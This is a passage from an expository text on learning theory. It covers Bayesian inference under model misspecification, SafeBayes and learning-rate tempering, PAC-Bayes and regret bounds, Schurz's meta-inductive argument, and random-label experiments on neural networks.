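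e^(n × (D(p, q₂) − D(p, q₁))).

If candidate q₁ has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth than candidate q₂, the posterior odds of q₁ against q₂ grow exponentially with the number of observations. The posterior therefore usually concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler projection of the truth onto the model.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts a wrong likelihood with a poor prior. When each candidate has finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not correct a wrong likelihood. How much harm this does depends on the question. Gelman and Shalizi point out that the model's closest distribution to the true one may or may not give accurate values for the quantities that interest a scientist.

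There may also be no single closest candidate. Suppose that thresholds of 43 and 44 are both right about every input except 43, whose label is decided by a fair coin toss each time it comes up. The two thresholds are then equally close to the truth. After a hundred draws of that input, one label will typically have come up about ten more times than the other, and a learner who assumes 10% noise will consider one threshold 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable as the other. Later the other label will pull ahead, and the learner will become just as sure of the other threshold. Gelman and Shalizi note that a posterior can alternate like this forever.

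The same overconfidence can affect intervals. When a fairly simple Bayesian model is correct and there are plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Jewson explains that under misspecification the posterior generally has the wrong width, so its intervals no longer have this coverage.

Even the distribution in the model that is closest to the true one can predict labels poorly. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, by Grünwald and Langford, gives an example with three yes-or-no features. A coin toss determines the label. One feature, picked at random each time, shows the label, and the other two both show the result of a second toss. Always predicting from the same feature gives the wrong label a third of the time.

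We can also average three distributions with equal weights, where each gives probability 1 to the label that a different feature shows. When all three features agree, the average gives probability 1 to the correct label. When they disagree, it gives probability 2/3 to the label that two features show, but the third feature is always correct. This happens half the time, so the predictor errs half the time. Its divergence is still only 0.55, while no distribution based on a single feature gets below 0.64. A Bayesian whose model contains all such averages will therefore probably converge on a predictor that is no better than a coin toss.

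### A posterior that never finds the best hypothesis

In Grünwald and Langford's main result, which is more troubling, the closest distribution does belong to the hypothesis with the lowest risk, but the posterior never concentrates on it.

A hypothesis that only outputs labels gives no probabilities, so a Bayesian must first turn it into a distribution. Grünwald and Langford assume, as with the noisy-label threshold learner, that the label disagrees with the hypothesis with the same probability θ at every input. They put one prior on the hypotheses and another on θ. To check whether this was reasonable, they described their hypotheses to three Bayesians, who all proposed the same conversion.

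Each input is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and each hypothesis predicts that the label equals one particular entry. One good hypothesis is wrong at random 20% of the time. The others are all correct on the 30% of examples that are easy. On the remaining 70%, each is wrong with probability one half, independently of the others, so its risk is 35%.

A bad hypothesis gets every hard example in a sample of n right with a probability of about 2^(−0.7n). There are infinitely many bad hypotheses, so at least one of the first 2^(0.7n) or so will probably get them all right. The prior gives hypothesis number k a weight of roughly 1/k, so this hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^(−0.70n). The good hypothesis starts with a fixed weight, but its mistakes reduce its likelihood to (0.2^0.2 × 0.8^0.8)^n, or about 2^(−0.72n), even with θ set to its best value of 0.2.

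| | Good hypothesis | Lucky hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20% | 35% |
| Training error | About 20% | 0% |
| Prior weight | Fixed | About 2^(−0.70n) |
| Likelihood at the best θ | About 2^(−0.72n) | 1 |
| Prior × likelihood | About 2^(−0.72n) | About 2^(−0.70n) |

The lucky hypothesis is more probable by a factor that grows with n. It will get about half of the next hard examples wrong, but by then another hypothesis further down the list will fit the whole larger sample. A learner that picks the most probable hypothesis therefore keeps moving from one bad hypothesis to another, and its risk stays at 35% however much data it sees. Slightly different proportions can bring the risk arbitrarily close to 36.1%.

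A learner who averages over the whole posterior might avoid this problem, because the coin tosses of many bad hypotheses could cancel out. Grünwald and Langford change the example to prevent this. In their new version, 40% of examples are hard, and even the good hypothesis guesses on these. On the easy ones, the good hypothesis is always right, while the bad hypotheses all make the same mistake a little under 10% of the time, so averaging does not remove it. The good hypothesis still has a risk of 20%, but the averaging learner's risk can stay as high as about 25.8%. Grünwald and Langford suspect, but have not proved, that the gap can be as large as for the other learner. They do prove a limit on how often the averaging learner is wrong. For example, if the best hypothesis has a risk of 5%, the averaging learner's long-run share of mistakes is at most 29%.

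The learner can fail even if its prior is right about which hypotheses are likely to be best. The result still holds if the best hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's prior and the problem is built around it. But the shape of the prior matters. If the weights fell off like 1/k² instead of 1/k, the lucky hypothesis in the table would start with a weight of only about 2^(−1.4n), and the good one would outweigh it. The construction can still make a learner with such a prior fail, but only when the best hypothesis has a lower risk, such as 10%, and the gap is then much smaller. The underlying error is in the likelihood, which treats the other entries of the list as irrelevant once the good hypothesis's prediction is known. Those entries are very informative, because they all agree on easy examples.

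A learning theorist can use the same prior without falling into this trap. By a result of Blumer and colleagues known as the Occam's razor bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis h has a risk of at most its training error plus

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The lucky hypothesis has zero training error, but the added term brings its total to about 0.49, while the good hypothesis's total approaches 0.20. Grünwald and Langford prove that choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total, with δ shrinking as the sample grows, leads to the lowest risk in the class for any source of i.i.d. data.

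The failure requires a class with infinite VC dimension, so a threshold learner is safe from it. With N hypotheses, the construction causes trouble only in samples smaller than about log₂ N. That is 20 examples for a million hypotheses, but 10,000 for a class with 10,000 yes-or-no settings. Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet their exact problem in practice. They say they wanted to encourage research into which kinds of misspecification Bayesian inference can tolerate, not to show that it is bad.

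### Weakening the likelihood

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports a similar failure in linear regression, a much more ordinary method. In one experiment, a coin toss decides how each data point arises. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus noise. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The best polynomial is the flat line y = 0, but after a hundred points the Bayesian prediction is a wavy curve. The points at (0, 0) cause the failure even though they lie exactly on the best line, and the learner does well when it trains only on the other points.

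This happens because an average of bad curves can make good probability forecasts. The wavy curves nearly agree at x = 0 and diverge elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wider away from it. That matches the uneven noise better than any single curve with constant noise can. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect "hypercompression". The averaged forecast scores so well that the data don't shift the posterior towards the flat line.

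Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the threshold example with 10% noise, η = 1/2 means that a disagreement divides a threshold's weight by three instead of nine. In Grünwald and Langford's first construction, η = 0.9 is already enough, because the good hypothesis's weight then shrinks as 2^(−0.65n), more slowly than the lucky one's, which still shrinks as 2^(−0.70n). More generally, Grünwald and van Ommen show that in their setting a small enough η gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayesian updating in a different model that contains the truth, so the usual consistency theorems apply, although learning is slower.

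The right η depends on the unknown source of the data. Grünwald's SafeBayes method tries a range of values. For each η, it goes through the data in order, forming the posterior from the earlier examples and scoring the next one by the average loss of a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior. It keeps the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring the averaged forecast instead rewards hypercompression and worked very badly in the experiments, although it is the more Bayesian choice.

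In the main experiments, the learner had 50 features to choose from, of which four mattered. Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, with half of the points at the origin, standard inference used far too many features, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even larger ones with 100 features. SafeBayes did nearly as well as the standard method when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points to reach the same accuracy as it had with the correct model, which is reasonable because half of the points carried little information.

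These experiments used finite samples and finitely many features, so they suggest inconsistency without proving it. The paper calls its data "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks if the points at the origin vary a little. But the paper cites a study by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes clearly beat the standard method on data about temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

Later work suggests that adjusting the learning rate is less of a general cure than it seemed. Statisticians have proposed many ways to set it, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) observes that they reflect different goals. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), a method that aims for correct coverage may produce different posteriors for the same model depending on whether the user asks for 90% or 95% coverage.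 *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) explains that a single learning rate can correct the uncertainty about several quantities at once only if the posterior is too narrow or too wide by the same factor for all of them. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a recent proposal to choose the learning rate by comparing simulated data with real data, and proves that this check cannot distinguish one learning rate from another in a standard linear model with normal noise.

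A more radical option is to replace the likelihood. Jewson describes posteriors that multiply the prior by e^(−loss), where the loss can be any measure of poor performance, such as the number of mistakes. This focuses learning on the errors the user cares about and limits the influence of outliers, which can dominate an ordinary likelihood. But doubling the loss makes the posterior much more concentrated without changing which hypothesis is best, so the user again has to choose a scale. The resulting weights are also harder to interpret as degrees of belief.

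### Checking the model and revising it

A lower learning rate can limit the damage from a wrong model, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Gelman and Shalizi think that finding out is the scientist's job. They distinguish the scientist from the "Bayesian agent", an idealized learner that only updates a prior and is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The scientist is usually certain that none of the hypotheses is exactly true, so Gelman and Shalizi want the scientist to compare simulated data with the real data, as described earlier.

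In the example with the exception, suppose the learner has seen 5,000 examples and has settled on the threshold 43 with 3% noise. A plot of the mistakes by input would reveal the exception, because the fitted model predicts four or five mistakes in about 150 draws of 70, 71 and 72, but every one of those draws is a mistake. A count of all the mistakes would not reveal it, because the fitted noise rate already matches the total. With only fifty examples, the plot would show one or two mistakes in that range, which would look like noise.

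Gelman and Shalizi run such checks to learn how a model fails, since they take for granted that it is false. Physicists in 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had a replacement, and they could not have learned this from a method that only compares the posterior probabilities of listed alternatives. Adding "none of the above" to the list does not solve the problem, because nobody can say how probable the data are under that option, and any figure chosen would change the posterior substantially.

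A subjective Bayesian would blame the stated prior. Someone who finds the pattern at 70 to 72 convincing never really gave such exceptions a probability of zero, and a prior that matched their beliefs would have included them. In this example, even a very small probability is enough for the learner to find the exception. Suppose the learner gives a total probability of one in a million to rules that reverse a threshold's labels on one unbroken run of inputs. There are about half a million of these rules, so each starts out about five billion times less probable than the threshold 43. With 10% noise, eleven draws from the exceptional range would make up this difference, and the learner would have them after about 370 examples, without needing a separate check.

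This answer works for exceptions that the learner thought of in advance. Gelman and Shalizi reply that however many possibilities they list, there are always others they did not think of. Grünwald and Langford add that a prior broad enough to cover every rule and every pattern of noise may need far more data. Checking seems the better policy for anyone who cannot list all the possibilities, although the subjective Bayesian can fairly object that a prior revised after looking at the data no longer states what anyone believed beforehand. The theorist has the same difficulty, because a class enlarged after plotting the mistakes was not fixed in advance, so its guarantee requires fresh examples.

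### When the examples are not i.i.d.

The agnostic guarantee survives a wrong class, but it needs i.i.d. examples. Without them, it can be as misleading as a misspecified posterior.

Suppose a database error copies each of fifty examples a hundred times, and the theorist takes the 5,000 records to be independent. The theorist would still calculate from the formula that every training error is within 0.029 of the risk in at least 95% of samples. But with the exception at 70 to 72, the training error of the threshold 43 alone differs from its risk by more than 0.029 in about 41% of samples. A Bayesian who makes the same mistake counts every label a hundred times and becomes far too confident. A learning rate of 1/100 would correct this exactly, but real dependence, such as that between successive days of weather, is seldom so simple.

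The guarantee can also fail because the new cases come from a different distribution. If 70, 71 and 72 make up 30% of the cases after training, the threshold 43 has a risk of 30%, although the theorist's limit was 5.9%. The Bayesian who settled on 43 with 3% noise still expects to err 3% of the time. A Bayesian whose model was correct could recalculate the expected error for the new mix of inputs, because the posterior over thresholds does not depend on how often each input comes up.

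The rule may also change over time. Suppose there is no exception and 10% of labels are wrong at random, but after 5,000 examples the true threshold moves from 43 to 60. A Bayesian who assumes one permanent threshold will keep preferring 43 until about 5,000 more examples have arrived, because until then 43 gives the fewest total mistakes. Empirical risk minimization over all the data does the same.

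A Bayesian learner can do much better if its prior allows for change. Suppose the prior includes a 1-in-1,000 chance before each example that the threshold jumps to a random new value. The learner will then switch to 60, or close to it, within a few dozen examples. It can also estimate how quickly its knowledge goes out of date. After 500 more unlabeled cases, it gives a probability of about 61% that the threshold has not moved. The i.i.d. guarantee provides no such figure. But the learner's figure depends on the prior describing the change correctly. If the threshold drifts slowly instead of jumping, this model is misspecified too.

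Some results in learning theory do not need the i.i.d. assumption. The bound on the regret of a Bayesian mixture, discussed above with Solomonoff's prior, holds for every sequence of data, including one whose source changes. It guarantees only that the mixture will predict nearly as well as each hypothesis in it, so it is of little use if none of those hypotheses accounts for the change.

Either kind of learner can detect an unforeseen change by counting its mistakes, if it keeps receiving labelled examples. A threshold with a risk of 5.9% has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of making twenty or more mistakes in a hundred fresh cases, while one with a risk of 30% nearly always does. A learner that never receives the correct answers cannot detect the change this way.

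## Bounds that combine a prior with a guarantee

The proof of the finite-class guarantee gives each of the 101 thresholds an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. A learner can instead divide δ unequally, for instance according to a prior. The guarantee still holds for every source of independent examples, but it is stronger for the hypotheses the prior favours.

### Unequal shares of the failure probability

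Before seeing the data, the learner gives each hypothesis h a weight π(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. The share of h is π(h) × δ. As before, a hypothesis with a risk above ε fits n independent examples with a probability below e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to π(h) × δ and solving for ε gives each hypothesis its own limit. Since the shares add up to at most δ, the union bound still works. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h that fits the sample has a risk of at most

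(ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With fifty examples and δ = 0.05, a threshold with a weight of 1/101 has the same limit as before, 15.2%. A weight of 1/2 lowers the limit to 7.4%, and a weight of 0.0001 raises it to 24.4%.

The guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes the weights, provided that the learner chooses them before seeing the data. Poor weights only make the limits looser. The learner whose prior gave 97 times as much weight to the threshold 41 as to any other has a limit of 7.4% for 41 and 16.6% for each other threshold. If the true threshold is 44, this learner's 97% confidence in 41 is misplaced, but its limits still hold in at least 95% of samples.

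Unequal weights also allow infinite classes. Suppose the threshold can be any positive whole number t, and the learner gives each t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The limit is then 21% for a threshold of 42 and 61% for a threshold of one million.

A learner could even give some weight to all 2^100 labellings of the hundred inputs. But with fifty examples, the formula gives a limit below 100% only for labellings with a weight above about 4 × 10^(−21), and at most one labelling in about five billion can have that much weight. This illustrates Ebtekar and colleagues' remark that preferences over a universal class can rule out underfitting, but they prevent overfitting only if they happen to suit the problem.

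### Structural risk minimization

A learner can also divide δ among whole classes of hypotheses. Vapnik and Chervonenkis did this in the 1970s in a method called structural risk minimization. The learner lists several classes in advance, usually from small to large, and gives each a weight that determines its share of δ. Each class has its own limit on the gap between training error and risk, calculated from its share of δ and its size or VC dimension. The learner chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and limit, so the limit acts as a penalty on the larger classes.

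The earlier rule labels the inputs from 43 to 98 as 1 and the rest as 0. The best threshold mislabels 2% of inputs, and one interval labels every input correctly. If the learner lists the thresholds first and the intervals second, with a weight of 1/2 each, it chooses an interval only if that lowers the training error by more than the difference between the penalties.

| Examples | Difference between the penalties | How often the learner chooses an interval |
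|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 percentage points | 5% of samples |
| 500 | 1.9 percentage points | 54% of samples |
| 5,000 | 0.6 percentage points | Practically always |

The learner thus moves to the larger class once it has enough data, without knowing the true rule.

In his 2026 paper on regularization, Sterkenburg uses this method to argue for trading fit for simplicity. His earlier core argument recommended a simple class, which is of little help to people who don't know enough to justify choosing one. The new argument covers rich classes such as the class of all polynomials, which has infinite VC dimension but can be divided by degree into classes of finite VC dimension.

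No method has a PAC guarantee for such a rich class. A weaker standard lets the required number of examples depend on the hypothesis the learner competes with, but not on the source of the data. Structural risk minimization meets this standard, and Sterkenburg proves that empirical risk minimization does not. In his proof, the source gives each example the competing hypothesis's label with probability 2/3 and the opposite label otherwise. A learner that minimizes training error copies the wrong labels of inputs it has seen only once. For every large enough sample size, some source of this kind makes the learner's risk exceed the competing hypothesis's by at least 1/48, with probability greater than 1/45.

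The argument may seem circular, since the penalties help only if an early class contains a good hypothesis. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for facts about the subject under study. Sterkenburg replies that the learner gains much if an early class is good and loses little if none is. He considers a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. By his formula, the penalty for the 25th class is 56% of the penalty for using the largest class alone, and the penalty for the 100th class is only 2% higher than it. The division lowers the penalty for 95 of the hundred classes.

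This doesn't help much if the bound for the largest class was already useless. Sterkenburg therefore adds that the learner can usually tell whether it has been lucky. A low training error in an early class is a good sign, because the penalty there is small. A high training error in an early class, or a hypothesis chosen from a very late class, is a reason to start again with a different list.

The argument gives a good reason to commit to some ordering of classes before seeing the data. Sterkenburg acknowledges that it doesn't show which ordering to use, and that he has not ruled out other methods with similar guarantees. He mentions cross-validation as a candidate.

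### Spreading the choice over several hypotheses

Structural risk minimization ends with a single hypothesis. In the threshold example, the learner would have to choose between 41, 42, 43 and 44, although all four fit the data equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that instead uses the data to choose a probability distribution ρ over the hypotheses. For each new case, it draws a hypothesis from ρ and predicts with it, so its risk is the average risk of the hypotheses, weighted by ρ. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester began this line of work in the late 1990s, and Olivier Catoni developed it further.

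The derivation compares ρ with a distribution π that the learner fixed before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ρ, π), which is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) under ρ, measures how far ρ has moved from π. For any function g that assigns a number to each hypothesis,

average of g under ρ ≤ D(ρ, π) + ln(average of e^g under π).

This is the change-of-measure inequality. Its proof starts by subtracting D(ρ, π) from the left side, which leaves the average under ρ of ln(π(h) × e^g(h) / ρ(h)). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of π(h) × e^g(h) / ρ(h) under ρ is at most the average of e^g under π.

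Now let g(h) be λ times the difference between the risk of h and its training error, where λ is a positive number chosen in advance.

- For any one hypothesis, the average of e^g over samples is at most e^(λ²/(8n)). This is a step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, and it requires independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1.
- Because π does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over the hypotheses as well.
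- A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with a probability of at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^g under π is at most e^(λ²/(8n))/δ.

Substituting this into the inequality and dividing by λ gives the PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution ρ at once,

average risk ≤ average training error + (D(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

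The learner may look at the data before choosing ρ because the bound covers every ρ.

In the threshold example, let π give all 101 thresholds equal weight and let λ be 50. If ρ puts all its weight on one threshold that fits, D(ρ, π) is ln 101 and the limit is 27.7%. If ρ is spread equally over the four that fit, D(ρ, π) falls to ln(101/4) and the limit falls to 24.9%. Both limits are higher than 15.2% because this version of the bound also applies to hypotheses that make mistakes.

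The advantage is larger when the threshold can be any real number from 0 to 100. With fifty examples, the VC bound was vacuous, but a learner that starts from a uniform π and spreads ρ evenly between 40 and 44 again gets a limit of 24.9%. If it picks a single real number instead, D(ρ, π) is infinite.

Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, study a similar case, a method that outputs the exact average of its data. The PAC-Bayes bound for this method is infinite for every prior. They get a finite bound by dividing the data into blocks and measuring how much the output depends on each block. This bound limits only the average error over samples, and they prove that a comparable bound that holds with high probability is impossible in general.

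### How Bayes's rule reappears

The learner can choose ρ to make the bound as low as possible. Only the average training error and D(ρ, π)/λ depend on ρ. Applying the change-of-measure inequality with g(h) equal to −λ times the training error shows how low their sum can go. It reaches this minimum when

ρ(h) ∝ π(h) × e^(−λ × training error of h).

This looks like Bayes's rule with the exponential in place of the likelihood. With fifty examples and λ = 50, each mistake divides a threshold's weight by e, or about 2.7, as it would for a Bayesian who assumed that 27% of labels were wrong. With 5,000 examples, the λ that gives the lowest bound for a single threshold is about 550, and each mistake reduces a threshold's weight by only about 10%. A Bayesian who assumed that 10% of labels were wrong would divide the weight by nine. To match the smaller reduction, this Bayesian would have to raise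 the likelihood to the power 0.05. This is the remedy for misspecification described earlier, with a very low learning rate.

Using the average log loss in place of the training error recovers Bayes's rule exactly. The log loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the observed label. Multiplying the average by −n and taking the exponential gives the likelihood, so with λ = n the best ρ is the ordinary posterior.

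The bound does not extend as easily to log loss, which is infinite if a hypothesis gives an observed label a probability of zero. Frey and colleagues state that such derivations need a limit on the average of an exponential like e^g. Losses with a fixed range always satisfy this condition. Thresholds with 10% noise do too, because their log loss is either 0.11 or 2.30.

Even then, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful when λ = n. For these thresholds, the last term of the bound is 0.60 regardless of the number of examples. If 10% of labels really are wrong, the best threshold has an expected log loss of 0.33, so the bound is never below 0.93, which is higher than the loss of 0.69 from giving every label a probability of 1/2. The posterior does well in this case, but this bound cannot establish that. A smaller λ would make the last term shrink, but the posterior would learn more slowly.

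The words "prior" and "posterior" also mean something different in PAC-Bayes bounds. Frey and colleagues stress that the prior need not represent anyone's beliefs, and users often choose one that makes the calculation easy.

| | Bayesian inference | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beliefs, or an assumed model of the truth | Any distribution fixed before the data |
| Posterior | Follows from the prior and the likelihood | Any distribution, however the learner chose it |
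| Effect of a poor prior | Misplaced confidence | A looser bound |
| Conclusion | Probability of a statement, given this sample | A limit on average risk that holds in most samples |

For the learner that favoured 41, using its own prior as π, its posterior as ρ and λ = 50 gives a limit of 19.8%. This is lower than the other learner's 24.9% because its posterior differs less from its prior. If the true threshold is 44 and all inputs are equally likely, its average risk is 2.9%, so the bound holds even though the posterior gives the true threshold a probability of only 1%.

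### Guarantees for any sequence of data

All the bounds so far assume independent examples. A learner can do without this assumption if it predicts the labels one at a time and sees each true label before predicting the next. The guarantee then limits its regret relative to the best hypothesis.

For the log loss, the bound given earlier for Solomonoff's prior holds for any Bayesian mixture. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis h by at most ln(1/π(h)). The first bound above also contains this term, which grows as the weight π(h) shrinks. With equal weights on 101 thresholds, the excess loss is at most about 4.6 in total. Over 5,000 examples, this is less than 0.001 per example, even if someone chose the inputs by hand.

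Computer scientists have extended this result to other losses under the name "prediction with expert advice". Suppose K experts each forecast the next label with a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the label. The learner forecasts a weighted average of their forecasts. Copying the expert with the best record so far can fail badly, because an opponent can choose labels that make each new leader wrong. Each expert's weight is proportional to e^(−η × the expert's total loss so far). Let W be the average of these exponentials over the experts, so W starts at 1.

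After n rounds, W is at least e^(−η × the best expert's loss)/K. In each round, W changes by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). The step from Hoeffding's proof shows that this factor is at most e^(−η × the learner's loss + η²/8). Combining the two limits on W gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn/8,

which is √(n × ln K / 2) for the best choice of η. If we divide by n and write λ for ηn, this becomes (ln K)/λ + λ/(8n), which has the same form as the terms added in the PAC-Bayes bound.

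With the 101 thresholds as experts, the regret over 5,000 examples is at most 107. If the best threshold makes 500 mistakes, the learner's total loss is at most 607. A learner that must answer 0 or 1 can answer 1 with probability equal to its forecast. Its expected number of mistakes is then also at most 607, provided the labels do not depend on its random choices.

### Whether track records can justify induction

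The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these bounds to answer Hume. He calls the policy of weighting the available methods by their past success meta-induction. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* reconstructs the argument in two steps. The first is the regret bound, which guarantees that meta-induction will do nearly as well as the best of those methods in the long run, whatever the world is like. The second is the observation that science has so far predicted better than rivals such as horoscopes, so meta-induction favours science today. The argument avoids the circularity Hume identified because a theorem, rather than past success, justifies relying on track records.

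In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach similarly argued that projecting observed frequencies into the future must succeed if any method can. Critics replied that a clairvoyant might correctly predict events whose frequencies never settle. Schurz can include the clairvoyant among the available methods, and meta-induction will follow the clairvoyant's forecasts if they prove accurate.

David Wolpert objects that meta-induction is no better than any other method when averaged over all possible sequences. For events coded 0 or 1, a forecast of p has a loss of p if the event is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1, so its average loss is 1/2 whatever p is. Wolpert's theorems normally exclude the inputs in the training sample. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he compares this exclusion to considering only search methods that never revisit a point. Meta-induction needs no such exclusion,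 because every event is new when the learner forecasts it.

To see how his result fits with the regret bound, suppose there are ten events and two experts, one who always forecasts 0 and one who always forecasts 1. If all ten events are 1s, exponential weighting with the best η has a total loss of 1.2, while a constant forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 5. If the events alternate, the weighted forecasts have a loss of 5.9. Over all 1,024 sequences, the average loss is exactly 5 for both methods. In longer sequences, the most that meta-induction can gain over the constant forecast grows in proportion to n, while the most it can lose grows only like √n. The averages are still equal because irregular sequences vastly outnumber regular ones.

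Wolpert's result is therefore compatible with Schurz's theorem. Much like Wolpert's earlier critics, Schurz replies that Wolpert's result counts against meta-induction only for someone who gives all sequences equal weight.

Sterkenburg accepts the theorem but questions how much follows from it. One objection is that the most successful method need not determine the forecast. Suppose science has 30% of the weight and ten astrologers have 7% each. If the astrologers all agree and science disagrees with them, the weighted average will be closer to their forecast. The second step therefore works only if science has been so much more successful than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight. Sterkenburg also points out that the argument supports following science only for now, since a rival might do better in future. He still thinks even this limited conclusion would be an important result.

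His remaining worry, that the theorem compares the learner only with a chosen set of methods, seems the most serious. Consider a method that has made the same predictions as science until today but will make the opposite ones from tomorrow. Its track record is identical, so if the two started with equal weight, they still have equal weight, and their forecasts for tomorrow cancel out. Schurz answers that nobody has actually used such methods. He can also include methods that switch between the available ones, if they switch rarely enough. But no theorem about past losses can distinguish two methods with the same past. The learner favors science only if the imitator started with less weight or was left out, and that choice is an inductive bias. Schurz's argument is more convincing as a reply to someone who proposes a particular rival with a poor record.

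### Average cases and worst cases

Practitioners often complain that bounds based on the VC dimension require far too many examples. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) attribute this to three pessimistic assumptions: the true function is the hardest in the class, the inputs come from the hardest distribution, and the learner picks the worst hypothesis that fits the data. They instead assume that the true function is drawn from the learner's prior and that labels contain no noise. They study a Bayesian learner that predicts the more probable label, and another that draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses its prediction.

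For both learners, the probability of a mistake on each label is at most half the average information in that label, measured in bits. In the threshold example, the label of input 43 is 1 with probability 3/4, so it carries 0.81 bits on average. The first learner is wrong about it with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.375, both below the bound of about 0.41. Together, the labels carry at most log₂ 101, or 6.7, bits of information about which of the 101 thresholds is true. Each learner therefore makes at most 3.3 mistakes on average, however many inputs it sees and in whatever order.

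If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the class has VC dimension d, the probability of a mistake on the m-th example is at most d/m for the first learner and 2d/m for the second, for every prior and every distribution of inputs. The proof combines worst-case and Bayesian reasoning: another method is known to have an error of at most d/m for every true function in the class, and no method has a lower average error under the prior than the first learner.

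For real-valued thresholds, d is 1, so after fifty examples the limits are 2.0% and 3.9%. If the threshold and the inputs are all drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, the actual figures are 0.96% and 1.28%. Haussler and colleagues suspect that both general limits could be halved, which would bring them close to these figures.

The average-case approach also works for some classes with an infinite VC dimension, where no PAC guarantee is possible. As in structural risk minimization, the learner divides the class into smaller ones and gives each a share of the prior. If these have VC dimensions 1, 2, 3 and so on, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the average dimension weighted by share is 2. By the formula of Haussler and colleagues, the first learner then makes at most about eleven mistakes on average in its first 1,000 predictions. This average is over true functions drawn from the prior,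 so functions that belong only to a very large class hardly affect it, because they are rarely drawn.

Haussler and colleagues also consider a learner with the wrong prior. Suppose the true function is a fixed hypothesis h, and the learner draws its predictions from the posterior. If a share r of the posterior weight agrees with the next label, the learner errs with probability 1 − r, which is at most ln(1/r). Each label reduces the remaining weight to a share r of what it was, and the weight never falls below π(h), so the expected total number of mistakes is at most ln(1/π(h)). With equal weights on the 101 thresholds, the limit is 4.6 mistakes. For the learner that favoured 41, the limit is 5.3 if the true threshold is 44. If the prior gave 44 a weight of one in a billion, the limit would rise to 21, and if it gave 44 a weight of zero, there would be no limit.

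## Large neural networks as a test of both views

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic, which depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, so the arrangement of the layers determines the hypothesis class. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the error on a small batch of examples.

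Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce every labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For the hundred inputs of the threshold example, 201 weights can produce all 2^100 labellings. A learner that picked at random among the labellings that fit its sample would do no better than a coin toss on the other inputs. Yet large networks often fit their samples perfectly and still predict new cases well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

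### Training on random labels

The best-known experiment in the same paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million weights on 50,000 of these photographs, then repeated the training after replacing every label with a random one. They did the same with a larger network on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. The table shows the results of training without any of the usual techniques against overfitting.

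| Photographs | Labels | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network memorized all 50,000 random labels with the same training settings as before. Its accuracy on new examples was no better than guessing, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

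Any guarantee that depends only on the class and the sample size is therefore vacuous here. Such a guarantee must also hold for random labels, where the network had a training error of 0% and a risk of about 90%. Unless that sample was a rare exception, the guarantee must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points. For the network trained on true labels, it then gives an upper limit on risk of at least 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The network's actual error was about 14%. Rademacher complexity doesn't help, because it depends on the inputs but not on their true labels.

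The guarantee still holds, since 14% is below 90%. The experiment also doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem, under which a class with a finite VC dimension is learnable from enough examples. Networks of this kind have a finite VC dimension, but it is usually at least as large as the number of weights, so the theorem requires far more examples than anyone had.

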